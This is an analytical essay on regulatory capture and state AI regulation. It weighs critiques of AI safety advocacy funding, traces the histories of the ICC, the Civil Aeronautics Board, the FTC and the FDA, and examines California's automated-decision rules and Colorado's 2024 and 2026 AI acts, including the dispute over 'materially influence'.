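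The foundation argues that this voluntary framework then gained legal force as others cited it. The White House told federal agencies to draw on it, and bills in Virginia, Connecticut and Colorado made it a benchmark for companies that use AI in important decisions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, filed a complaint against OpenAI with the Federal Trade Commission that relied partly on the company's failure to follow the framework. Since the framework recommends hundreds of actions, an opponent can always find one that a company has missed. The danger is real even if everyone acts in good faith, because a state regulator might adopt such a framework to help define "ethical" without asking legislators whether they agree.

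On the foundation's facts, industry may have influenced the common template as much as activists did. State legislators who wrote the bills had been leading members of a working group convened by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit whose corporate members include OpenAI, Anthropic and the largest technology companies. The foundation concedes that it knows little about which outsiders took part. The Virginia and Connecticut bills had not become law when the foundation wrote, and Colorado has since replaced its version.

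Texas Policy Research's *Texas Lawmakers Tackle AI* opposed Senate Bill 1964, a 2025 proposal to bind state agencies to an AI code of ethics and give the Department of Information Resources broad power to make rules. Vendors could lose their contracts for breaching duties that the group considered vague, and the group objected to an "unelected agency" running the programme. Small suppliers have good reason to fear vague duties, because they cannot estimate the cost of complying. But the code concerned the state's own use of AI, and any large customer sets conditions for its suppliers. The group also wanted stricter limits on the proposed Texas AI council, which in its final form has no power to make binding rules.

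In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball worries about a wider set of interests. Advanced AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, financial firms and media companies, all represented by experienced lobbyists. A central regulator for general-purpose AI would give them a single place to slow the technology down. They could, for example, ask the regulator to require that a licensed professional review AI output. They would probably describe this as protecting patients or clients, and some would be right. Ball thinks elected legislators should make such trade-offs openly because they are political.

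This is a strong argument against giving one agency power over AI products in general. It applies less to the existing state bodies, whose powers are much narrower. Ball's alternative, in which private bodies certify developers, is not obviously safer. He expects philanthropists to be willing to fund such bodies, which could give donors with strong views on AI risk more direct influence than they have over a state agency. Ball was a fellow of the Foundation for American Innovation, so these two critiques are not fully independent.

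#### Philanthropic money

Much of the criticism of AI safety groups concerns their funding. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published by the conservative student newspaper The Stanford Review, Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. The alleged network includes political committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reports that the Trump administration has made a similar attack, and that critics say the attack distracts from growing public concern.

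Coefficient Giving is the critics' main target. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that the funder is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, although that total covers all its causes, including global health and animal welfare. Most of the $7 billion it has given since 2011 came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

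The best version of this criticism is that a regulator may hear one opinion from several apparently separate sources if a few donors fund the research that defines AI risk, the groups that lobby on it and the fellows who advise officials. Neither a large budget nor ordinary coordination among people who agree proves dependence on the same donors. But a regulator that consults five organisations should know whether they share a funder.

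The same dependence could benefit developers. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, and some of that money may go to organisations that are supposed to scrutinise AI companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, makes a related complaint about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. It argues that philanthropic and government interest in this risk brought officials closer to industry, because most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and industry-led, and so led to less regulation.

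### The case for the advocates

One objection is that advocacy groups are weaker than the AI industry. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The centre campaigns for limits on political money, and its total combines donors who disagree about regulation, but it is still far larger than any figure these sources give for advocates. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safety regulation, had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming the donors.

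The spending gap between industry and AI safety groups may be closing. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported a surge in spending by the safety side in October. Industry-friendly nonprofits are also at fault for concealing their donors, but secrecy is particularly awkward for safety campaigners who ask AI companies to be transparent.

Apart from money, developers have more staff to send to meetings than advocacy groups do, and only developers hold the confidential test results that a frontier-model regulator depends on. Wansley (2019) calls business associations the most important of the wealthy interest groups that deal with government repeatedly, but notes that scholars disagree about how much such groups achieve.

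Advocacy groups' strongest defence is that they may be asking the agency to do what the legislature told it to do. Yandle cites research by Barry Weingast and Mark Moran showing that the Federal Trade Commission followed the political balance of its key congressional committees in the 1970s, when critics accused it of running out of control. An agency that sides with campaigners may therefore be obeying elected politicians who agree with them. In Colorado, a group that asks for clear notices after an automated rejection is asking the regulator to enforce a duty that legislators enacted. In Texas, a group that claims to know what "ethical" requires cannot rely on the statute in the same way, because legislators did not say what the word requires.

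### Who wins, and how to recognise advocacy capture

The available evidence suggests, though not decisively, that organised business wins more often than advocates do. In Balla's Medicare study, a reform's intended beneficiaries had less influence than its opponents. New York's advocates lost the ban on dangerous releases despite favourable polls, although legislators won back the 72-hour reporting deadline. Tran and colleagues' citation counts show that advocates bring evidence to federal agencies, but not whether it changes decisions.

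Most of the material above concerns legislation or federal agencies. State AI regulators have made few decisions, and none of the critiques identifies a decision that meets Carpenter and Moss's test. The following observations would make a charge of advocacy capture more credible.

| Observation | Why it would matter | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A final rule adopts a demand that only one group made | It suggests movement toward that group | The demand follows the statute more closely than the draft did |
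| The agency punishes a company that achieved a rule's aim by another method | The public gains little from the extra burden | Officials cannot verify the other method |
| A group pays or helps to choose the staff who decide on its requests | It links the group's own actions to the outcome | Few qualified people work outside the industry |
| The agency keeps a requirement after its own data show no benefit | Only the group's priorities seem to support it | The data cover too short a period |

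A single row would not meet the test. Disagreement among advocates can help an investigator detect capture. If civil rights, privacy and safety groups all want a rule, broad public support may explain its adoption. A rule that one group wants and the others consider wasteful is more suspicious.

Colorado's rules on automated decisions offer an early chance to check, because the comments on the draft will be public. If the final definition of material influence is broader than the one in the August draft, the comments should show who asked for the change. It will be harder to judge whether the wider definition still fits the limit legislators wrote, "non-de minimis factor".

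## What happened to earlier agencies with vague mandates

Most of the evidence on how regulators with vague mandates respond to pressure comes from agencies much older than the state AI bodies. Several had mandates almost as vague as "ethical". The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads and later trucking, had to ensure that rates were "just and reasonable". The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes according to "public convenience and necessity". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) still polices "unfair" business practices.

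Writers on capture usually say that the railroad and airline regulators served industry and that activists led the FTC of the 1970s astray, and both accounts are partly true.

### Railroads and airlines

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railroads to charge "just and reasonable" rates and created a commission to apply the phrase. *The Folklore of Unfairness* (Herrine 2021) explains that reformers borrowed such terms from the courts, which had used them to regulate local markets before national corporations existed.

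The groups behind the law wanted different things. The free-market blog MasterResource credits the historian Gabriel Kolko with overturning, in the 1960s, the belief that regulation began as protection against monopoly. Kolko argued that businesses, including railroads, sought regulation to escape competition. Some evidence supports this. The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era* quotes Joseph Nimmo, the first head of the government's railroad statistics office, who reported that railroad managers generally wanted a confederation under government control that would divide traffic among them. But the same book traces the act to an 1876 bill that a Pittsburgh congressman introduced for independent oil producers, who were customers of the railroads. The 1887 act also banned pooling, the sharing of traffic or revenue, so it denied the managers the main thing Nimmo said they wanted.

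The historian William Novak's *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture* (2014) criticises how scholars came to treat capture as the normal fate of regulation. Novak sees bodies like the Commission as part of a long American effort to keep private economic power under public control. Herrine cites his finding that nearly all state legislatures in the early nineteenth century passed laws on how people could make and sell goods. On this reading, "just and reasonable" was an old standard that Congress applied to a new industry. *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* treats the act as neither solely a railroad cartel nor solely a cure for railroad abuses. It argues that the result depended on which interests had allies on the relevant committees and in each chamber. This explanation seems to fit best, since the law banned pooling but left the proper level of rates undefined.

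The Commission's later conduct was mixed too. The Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that the Commission had no power to set future rates, and Congress granted that power only in 1906. The historian Albro Martin argued that the Commission then refused so many increases that it starved the railroads of investment, which a captured agency would be unlikely to do. Its protective period came later, after Congress put interstate trucking under its authority in 1935 with the railroads' support. The Commission then restricted which truckers could carry which goods on which routes. The law also made carriers publish their rates and forbade any other charge, even a discount, unless the Commission found the published rate unreasonable. This stopped railroads from secretly favouring large customers, but it also discouraged price competition.

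Airline regulation protected existing companies from the start. According to FindLaw (1998), when Congress passed the Civil Aeronautics Act in 1938, people thought the young industry needed protection and subsidy to develop because railroads still dominated passenger travel. The act grandfathered existing airlines by guaranteeing certificates to those that could show they were already flying. Other applicants had to prove "public convenience and necessity", and the act's policy statement called for only as much competition as the sound development of air travel required.

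The Civil Aeronautics Authority's *Civil Aeronautics Journal* (1940) reports some early decisions applying those words. In March 1940 the Authority, the Board's predecessor, let Northwest Airlines fly between Minneapolis–St Paul and Duluth but refused permission for other routes in the region. It let Continental add stops between Denver and El Paso, and it refused Condor Air Lines a grandfather certificate for a short route in California. One batch of decisions cannot prove bias, and Condor may have failed to show that it had been flying the route.

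Critics can fairly say that the Board kept newcomers off the main routes. It refused nearly a hundred petitions for new service between 1938 and the mid-1970s. Critics also often say that it did not admit a single new trunk airline in forty years, which is true, but partly by definition. Wikipedia's *Trunk carrier* explains that the trunk airlines were the scheduled carriers that received certificates between 1939 and 1941 because they were already in business, so no later company could become one. The Board did license other airlines after the Second World War, including charter lines, cargo lines and regional carriers that fed passengers to the trunks.

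Reform began inside the Civil Aeronautics Board. In the spring of 1975 its new chairman, John Robson, proposed an experiment that would let new and existing airlines start and stop service more freely. Critics could also point to airlines that flew only within California or Texas, which the Board did not regulate. Those airlines charged much lower fares than regulated airlines did for similar distances. Congress went further in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which scheduled the Board's abolition, and the Board closed at the end of 1984. Congress loosened rail and trucking regulation in 1980 and abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995.

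It is easy to see why Carpenter and Moss think the airline regulator comes closest to passing their test for capture, and why they doubt causation. The 1938 act already favoured established airlines, so the Board would have protected them to some extent without any lobbying. The act's wording also affected who could influence the Board. When a regulator must decide whether the public needs another airline, the existing airlines are obvious witnesses, and they will usually say no. No state AI body now decides whether the public needs a product, and a legislature that gave one this task would risk the same problem.

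### The FTC and "unfair" practices

Congress created the FTC in 1914 to stop "unfair methods of competition", and in 1938 it added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to protect consumers directly. Congress deliberately kept the mandate vague. According to a 1980 FTC policy statement, legislators thought any list of unfair practices would soon be out of date or leave loopholes, so they let the commission identify such practices, subject to court review.

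For decades the commission made little use of "unfair" as a separate idea. Howard Beales, a former director of its consumer protection bureau, dates the change to 1964, when the commission set out three criteria in a rule on cigarettes: whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and whether it substantially injured consumers or competitors. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled against the commission in a case involving the company Sperry & Hutchinson, but quoted the criteria with apparent approval. According to Beales, the commission then claimed that any one of the three was enough, so for a few years it could, in theory, ban a sales practice just for being unethical.

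Pressure to use this power came from the consumer movement. Herrine writes that in 1969 young lawyers working with the campaigner Ralph Nader accused the commission of colluding with big business, and that an American Bar Association report was only slightly less critical. Members of Congress then held repeated hearings on why the commission was not moving faster. A 1974 law let the commission write rules for whole industries, and by 1977 it had at least seventeen consumer rulemakings under way. President Carter consulted Nader about who should lead the commission and appointed Michael Pertschuk, who had worked on consumer laws as a Senate aide.

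The commission also paid outside groups to take part in its rulemakings. *Kept Critics* (1981), an attack published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, cites congressional testimony that 95% of this money between November 1978 and May 1979 went to supporters of more regulation. In seven major proceedings, the commission funded only advocates of the proposed rule. Companies could afford their own lawyers, which explains some of the imbalance, but a regulator that funds only its supporters will hear fewer objections to its proposals.

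#### The children's advertising proposal

The best-known of these rulemakings began in 1978. Westen, the official who ran it, describes the proposals in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (2006). The commission proposed to ban all television advertising to children too young to understand that advertisements are meant to sell them something. For older children, it would ban advertising of highly sugared products that damaged teeth. Makers of products such as soft drinks would have to disclose the nutritional risks or pay for messages warning about them.

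Westen presents the first ban as an ordinary use of deception law, on the grounds that a child who cannot tell an advertisement from a programme cannot guard against it. Mnookin and Foote (1980), in *The “kid vid” crusade*, objected that the commission relied mainly on unfairness, a much looser standard with few precedents. They quoted Pertschuk as "setting legal theory aside" and calling advertising to children "inherently unfair".

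The proposals threatened the cereal, sugar, sweets, toy and broadcasting industries, and Westen came to think that combining them in one proceeding was a mistake because it united every possible opponent. Even tobacco companies joined, fearing they would be next. The opponents raised $16 million, which Westen puts at a quarter of the FTC's budget. The Washington Post, a liberal newspaper, warned that the commission was becoming a "national nanny". In *Stoning the National Nanny*, a lecture on the episode, Pertschuk (1981) recalls expecting few politicians to side with junk food against the family. After the editorial, opponents could say that they were defending parents against the government.

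Pertschuk also blames himself for neglecting Congress. He took nearly a year to pay a courtesy call on Joseph Early, a Massachusetts Democrat on the subcommittee that controlled the FTC's funding, and by then a lobbyist for the sugar, cereal and broadcasting companies had already spoken to him. At a hearing in 1979, Early asked what the commission had ever done for the people of Worcester and walked out. Nobody with a stake in the commission's work had told him how it helped them. Pertschuk's staff then went through three days of the local newspaper and found fifteen advertisements, for discounted Levi's and other things, that showed benefits from that work. A year later Early praised the agency.

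#### What Congress did

A federal judge removed Pertschuk from the children's proceeding, ruling that a speech he had given showed bias. An appeals court reversed the decision, but he withdrew anyway. In 1980 the FTC became the first federal agency to shut down for lack of funding, according to Nextgov's *That time one agency shut down for one day and changed government* (2025). The closure lasted one day, though Beales remembers it as several.

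The *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* barred the FTC from basing any rule in the children's advertising proceeding on unfairness, but still allowed rules based on deception. For three fiscal years, the FTC also could not start new rulemakings on commercial advertising on grounds of unfairness. The act required the agency to publish notice of commissioners' meetings with outsiders about pending rules and to keep a public record of those meetings. The FTC also had to reserve a quarter of the money it used to fund participation in rulemakings for regulated businesses, and no participant could receive more than $75,000 for a single rulemaking.

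Defining the rule was nearly as hard as defending it. By 1981 the staff had concluded that very young children did not understand advertising, but they could not write a ban that reached those children alone. Only one programme, *Captain Kangaroo*, had an audience that was about half very young children. A threshold low enough to cover Saturday morning cartoons would also have covered programmes whose viewers were more than 80% older children and adults. The most popular programme among young children was *I Love Lucy*, a comedy for adults. A ban on advertising sugary foods was also problematic, because dried fruit and potato chips were among the worst foods for teeth. The staff also could not show that soft-drink advertising changed children's long-term views on nutrition. The commission ended the proceeding in October 1981, and Westen says politics was the main reason.

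The Federal Trade Commission narrowed its own mandate in December 1980. Its five commissioners, including Michael Pertschuk, agreed that an injury makes a practice unfair if it is substantial, benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it, and consumers could not reasonably have avoided it. They dropped the "unethical" criterion. In their view, truly unethical conduct almost always also injures consumers or violates public policy, and the commission had never relied on that criterion alone.

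The Federal Trade Commission's case against the pest-control company Orkin shows how the newer test works. Orkin had promised customers lifetime termite protection for a fixed annual fee, then raised the fee on 207,000 contracts. Each customer paid only about $7 more a year, but Orkin collected more than $7.5 million from the increase. In 1986 the commission found the increase unfair because it caused substantial total injury, customers could not have avoided it, and it brought them no offsetting benefit.

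Congress wrote the unfairness test into law in the *Federal Trade Commission Act Amendments of 1994*. The amendments let the FTC consider established public policies as evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the primary basis for that finding. They also ended payments to participants in rulemakings.

#### Activist drift, industry retaliation or both

Beales argues that the commission overreached and that Congress was right to restrain it. Some of the evidence comes from the commission's own side. Pertschuk concedes that many of the rules it proposed were too broad and potentially burdensome. The staff's trouble with *Captain Kangaroo* also suggests that the commission announced a sweeping remedy before finding out whether anyone could draft it.

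Herrine calls this account folklore. He argues that the commission's initiatives were popular and that the businesses whose profits they threatened led the backlash. The timing partly supports him, because a fight over whether Congress could veto FTC rules had held up the agency's funding in 1977, a year before the children's proposal. The 1980 act also supports him, because some of its restrictions had nothing to do with children's advertising. It barred rules on private product standards and let the FTC study the insurance business only at a congressional committee's request. Members of Congress also tried to block a rule requiring funeral directors to disclose their prices. One friendly legislator told Pertschuk that he could not help because his campaign treasurer was a leading funeral director. Pertschuk also notes that no industry witness at the Senate's 1979 hearings criticised a rule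 the commission had put into effect.

The commission drifted toward the consumer movement and companies then campaigned against it, but that sequence seems to fit only the children's rule, not the backlash as a whole. Members of Congress encouraged the drift in the 1970s, so it is weak evidence of capture by advocates. By the end of the decade several of those members had left, and Pertschuk writes that he failed to notice how much more conservative the oversight committee had become. The companies' campaign was deliberate and well funded, and it probably affected the 1980 act. In his signing statement, *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* (1980), President Carter warned against letting powerful interests turn to politics as an alternative to the legal process. But the act stopped well short of what business groups had sought. In *The FTC in the 1980's* (1981), a lawyer for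 the National Association of Manufacturers judged that the commission had warded off the worst of the attacks.

Herrine also argues that the officials who applied the 1980 statement limited the commission more than the statement itself did. President Reagan's transition team wanted unfairness defined solely by economic costs and benefits, and James Miller, who drafted its memorandum, became the FTC's chairman. Beales agrees that the commission almost entirely avoided using the unfairness power for much of the 1990s, and thinks this went too far. The 1994 amendments legally limit that power, but a regulator can also stop using a power it still has.

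### California's privacy agency

The California Privacy Protection Agency is the closest recent precedent for a state AI regulator, and its mandate on automated decisions was one sentence that left the technology undefined. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025) dates the first draft of its rules to July 2024 and the formal rulemaking to November. The ambitious draft covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, so a program that ranked job applicants for a manager could count. It also covered some targeted advertising and the use of personal data to train certain systems.

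The agency took comments from 22 November 2024 to 19 February 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), and received hundreds. Critics included the California Chamber of Commerce, which said in its submission that its members account for about a quarter of the state's private-sector jobs (CalChamber, 2025). The California Association of Realtors also objected, and repeated its concerns in a letter in the agency's file of later comments (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) pressed for strict rules through several rounds of drafts.

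On 4 April 2025 the agency's board asked its staff to scale the draft down, as IAPP's *CPPA Board tees up new consultation* reports. On 23 April Governor Gavin Newsom sent the board a letter urging a lighter touch, which KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side* called unusual. *Battle Over California’s Proposed AI Rules*, from the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, says he was concerned that the rules would stifle innovation and drive AI companies out of the state. On 1 May the board voted unanimously to seek comment on a much narrower draft, and it adopted the final rules that July.

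| Subject | Draft of November 2024 | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that replace or "substantially facilitate" a human decision | Those that replace or substantially replace a human decision |
| Artificial intelligence | Separate provisions on AI | None |
| Targeted advertising | A right to opt out of some tracking for adverts | Not covered as an automated decision |
| Training certain systems on personal data | A right to opt out | No right to opt out |
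| Decisions covered | Included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Those three removed; jobs, housing, lending, education and health care kept |

The change to the systems covered probably matters most. A company can fall outside the final rules if a person who understands the software's output reviews it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Many employers already have a manager who could fill that role.

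EPIC (2025) said the May draft had been "significantly weakened" after "immense pressure" from the technology industry, some legislators and Newsom. Mondaq's *California Regulator Releases Updated Draft Regulations, Scales Back Proposed AI Privacy Rules* (2025) also described intense opposition from all three. The law firm Kilpatrick's *AI Deregulatory Trends Continue* (2025) described a retreat too, but interpreted the longer second comment period as an effort to hear from both industry and civil society. According to IAPP, board members generally saw the changes as lowering the cost of compliance.

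These accounts agree on who was pressing and disagree on whether it was improper. The board asked for a narrower draft nineteen days before Newsom's letter, which is evidence against giving him all the credit or blame, though the board may already have known his views, and he appoints its chair. The agency also had legal and practical reasons to retreat. Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reports that the revisions addressed possible constitutional defects in the rules on risk assessments. The agency had one year to finish or start again, which made a draft that would survive a second round of comments more attractive.

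Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the rules clearly moved toward what business wanted, and the intent is also clear. It is harder to show that the rules departed from the public interest. The final rules provide the rights to information and to opt out that voters asked for in 2020, but for fewer systems than the agency first thought necessary. A privacy agency may also have had good reason to leave general AI policy to legislators. The agency appears to have drifted toward industry, and an elected governor pushed in the same direction, but the public record does not establish capture.

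The rules have not been corrected, and they may not need to be. The requirements on automated decisions do not yet bind businesses, so there is no evidence on how many systems fall outside them.

### The drug regulator

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also had broad discretion and faced pressure from rich companies, but it has generally resisted that pressure better. Since 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, US law has required companies to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it. Since 1962 they have also had to provide "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that it works. The 1962 law still leaves much to the agency's judgement, including how large the studies should be and how much risk a benefit justifies.

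*Reputation and Power* (2010), Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, attributes the agency's independence largely to its reputation. The famous example is thalidomide, a sedative that a US company applied to sell in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer reviewing the application, kept asking for better evidence of safety while the company complained to her and her superiors. Doctors elsewhere then found that the drug caused severe birth defects. Kelsey became a national hero, and Congress passed a stronger drug law in 1962.

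Carpenter's explanation is that several audiences with different interests were watching the agency. Scientists could criticise its standards of evidence, doctors had to trust the drugs it approved, and legislators could hold hearings when a medicine harmed people. Drug companies wanted faster approvals, but they also benefited when patients believed that an approved drug worked. An official who gave way to one company would have risked losing the respect of the other audiences. Weingast's budget study, in which the FDA was the only agency that fitted no theory, is at least consistent with an agency that answered to more than two sides.

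The Food and Drug Administration has not resisted every kind of pressure. In the late 1980s AIDS activists demanded faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency sped up approvals for serious illnesses. Many people now regard that as an improvement. Its 1995 approval of the opioid painkiller OxyContin is a more serious mark against it. The label suggested that the drug's slow release reduced the risk of abuse, and the official who oversaw the review later went to work for the manufacturer.

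### Conditions that separate the cases

The drug and airline regulators both controlled entry to their markets, which Stigler thought was the favour industries most wanted, so that power does not explain the difference between them. The FDA can keep a product off the market, but it decides whether a drug is safe and works, and a competitor's lost sales are irrelevant to that. The Civil Aeronautics Board had to decide whether the public needed more service, which made a competitor's lost sales relevant. A state could give an AI regulator power to test products without asking it to judge how many companies the market should have.

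Evidence from outside the industry also helped. Drug companies pay for their own trials, but other scientists can criticise the methods and sometimes repeat the work. The airline regulator's critics became more persuasive once they could point to cheap flights within California and Texas. The FTC's staff had 60,000 pages of expert testimony on children's advertising, which helped them see that their proposal would not work. Outside evidence on frontier AI models is limited because DIGIT's incident reports are confidential.

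An agency also needs supporters who will notice when it is in trouble. The FTC found some late, when unions, consumer organisations and groups for older people formed a coalition to defend it. So many older people wrote to Congress about the funeral rule that some members became uneasy. Pertschuk thinks the coalition reassured legislators who already wanted to help, but that it could not reverse the general mood. An AI office whose work is mostly secret may find it hard to attract even that much support.

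Legislators used their ordinary powers both to correct the airline regulator and to weaken the FTC, so a reader who approves of only one of these interventions has to defend that position on the merits. Airline regulation lasted forty years before Congress ended it, whereas the FTC retreated within about three years of its proposal on children's advertising, and California's privacy agency retreated within six months of starting its formal rulemaking. For a new AI regulator, early retreat under political pressure may be a more immediate danger than the slow decline Bernstein described.

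These examples come from a handful of agencies that became famous, mostly because something went wrong. They are a poor basis for estimating how often vague mandates lead to capture, since agencies that apply general words sensibly for decades attract few histories. Even the FTC's record looks different when more of its rules are included. Collier Shannon Scott, a law firm, compared the children's proposal with the FTC's 2003 Do Not Call rule, which limits telemarketing. The FTC issued that rule quickly and Congress endorsed it enthusiastically, perhaps partly because it rested on a specific telemarketing law.

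The FDA is no better as a sample, because it was chosen for its success. A proper test would compare agencies with vague mandates to agencies with precise ones, including obscure agencies, where both groups regulated similar industries at about the same time. State licensing boards are closer in size to the AI offices than any of these federal agencies, and there are enough of them to compare.

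## Narrow statutes

After years of dispute over what the Federal Trade Commission could call "unfair", Congress wrote a three-part definition into law in 1994. State legislators can put the same kind of limit into an AI law from the start, hoping that organised interests will have less to fight over if the regulator has fewer open questions to settle.

### How drafting limits discretion

| Technique | Example from a state law | What the regulator no longer decides | What it still decides |
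|---|---|---|---|
| Defined harm | Colorado: a decision that "denies, terminates, revokes, or materially reduces or restricts" access to a job, loan or similar service | Which kinds of harm count | When a reduction is "material" |
| Numerical threshold | California's privacy law: about $28 million in yearly revenue, among other tests | Which companies are large enough to regulate | Almost nothing, until the figure goes out of date |
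| Listed duties | Colorado: a "plain language description" of a decision within thirty days | What a company must tell a rejected applicant | How much detail is enough |
| Closed list of powers | Texas AI council: no power that its chapter does not grant | Whether to take on new tasks | How to use the powers listed |
| Bar on binding rules | Texas AI council: no binding rules or guidance | Whether companies must obey it | What to recommend |

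California's law also covers smaller companies that handle data on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or that earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, contrasts this with Colorado's law on automated decisions, which applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits.

A closed list can prevent the kind of dispute that followed New York's smoking rules in the 1980s, when a health council relied on its power over "any matters affecting" public health. If its statute had listed only infectious disease and food safety, the council could not have made that argument.

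Precise-looking language can still leave a lot to judgement. Colorado's full definition of an "adverse outcome", which triggers most of a company's duties, uses "material" or "materially" seven times without defining either word.

### Colorado's two AI acts

Colorado has tried both a general duty and a list of specific duties. Its *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies that built or used "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The term covered unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on traits such as race, sex or disability. An employer that screened job applicants with AI would have needed a risk management programme and a yearly assessment of the system's effects.

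Few settled practices existed for this technology, so the attorney general would have had to work out what reasonable care required. A company that followed the act and the attorney general's rules would have been legally presumed to have taken reasonable care. Companies would therefore have had a strong incentive to lobby over those rules.

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, before the earlier act had come into operation.

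| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Notice, explanation, correction of data and human review |
| Systems covered | AI that is a "substantial factor" in an important decision | Technology that "materially influences" one |
| Work inside the company | Risk programme and yearly impact assessments | Records kept for three years |
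| Reports to the attorney general | Developers report discrimination risks within ninety days of finding them | None |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, with sixty days to cure where possible until 2030 |
| Rules | Optional | Required on two subjects, optional on others |

According to *A Deep Dive into Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act*, published by the National Association of Attorneys General, penalties under the 2024 act could reach $20,000 per violation.

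The new duties are easier to check, since it is simpler to establish whether a lender sent a notice within thirty days than whether it took reasonable care. But a lender could send every notice on time and still use a system that unfairly rejects applicants from one ethnic group. State anti-discrimination law still applies to such a system, and the new act divides the fault between the developer and the company using it. The act also voids contract terms that would let either company pass on liability for its own discrimination. But it no longer requires either company to look for such discrimination or report it to the state.

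The Colorado General Assembly narrowed the act's duties but not the attorney general's rulemaking power. The act requires two sets of rules and allows any others that are necessary to implement and clarify it. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming the office would need 0.4 of a full-time post. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that the August draft would create more work for companies than the statutes suggest.

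Detailed drafting also creates more places for mistakes. The legislature brought some of the act's rulemaking provisions into force at once and left the rest until January 2027. The list of early provisions should probably include the general rulemaking power, but it cites the next subsection instead, which covers joining parties to lawsuits. Read literally, the new power to clarify "materially influence" does not begin until the act takes effect. The attorney general's office also relies on the rulemaking power in the 2024 act, which may solve the problem.

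### The fight over "materially influence"

Most of the 2026 act depends on the phrase "materially influence." If a system's output does not materially influence a decision, the company owes the applicant no notice, explanation or review. To meet this test, the output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. The act allows the attorney general to clarify the phrase but does not require it.

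In August 2026, the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) sought public comment on which of two tests to adopt. Under what could be called the trivial-factor test, the act covers an output unless its effect on the decision was trifling, trivial or incidental. Under the substantial-factor test, an output can fall outside the act if independent information played a significantly larger role. Under both tests, a score, rank or recommendation about a person is presumed to have materially influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw it and the outcome was consistent with it, but the company can try to prove otherwise.

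Suppose a hiring manager sees that software has scored an applicant 40 out of 100, reads the whole application and rejects it. The presumption applies under both tests. Under the trivial-factor test, the employer's best defence would be a record of the manager's own judgement from before she saw the score, but no such record exists. Under the substantial-factor test, the employer could show that the manager independently reviewed substantial information that supported the rejection, understood the job and had authority to decide. The applicant would probably get an explanation under the trivial-factor test, but might well get nothing under the substantial-factor test.

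The trivial-factor test is closer to the ordinary meaning of "de minimis". But the act already excludes trivial uses in a separate clause, so "de minimis" could be read to exclude something more. Both readings are arguable, so legislators left much of the act's reach to the attorney general.

The substantial-factor test also reuses a phrase from the 2024 act but gives it a narrower meaning. In that act, a substantial factor was anything generated by AI that assisted a decision and could change the outcome. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* described "materially influence" as a higher bar than that. The attorney general's version of "substantial" is stricter than both.

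#### Who asked for the narrower test

Business groups wanted a narrower reading. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked for a tighter threshold and pointed to California's narrower rules on automated decisions. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, asked for the substantial-factor test on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The office adopted that test in an interim draft published on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, welcomed this but listed many remaining objections. The table compares some of the Chamber's September requests with its own account of the October draft.

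| Chamber's request in September | October draft |
|---|---|
| Use the substantial-factor test | Adopted |
| Confirm that people cannot demand correction of scores and predictions | Confirmed, as the act already provided |
| Let companies disclose categories of data sources instead of names | Names still required |
| Give companies time to comply after the rules are final | Date unchanged, but a cover letter promises to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" |
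| Remove extra requirements for human review | Still more detailed than the Chamber wants |

The Chamber won the point that most affects the act's reach and lost several others. It also wants to remove the presumption, arguing that a careful reviewer who independently agrees with the software would still trigger it. That is true, but the company can rebut the presumption and is the only party that knows how its reviewer decided.

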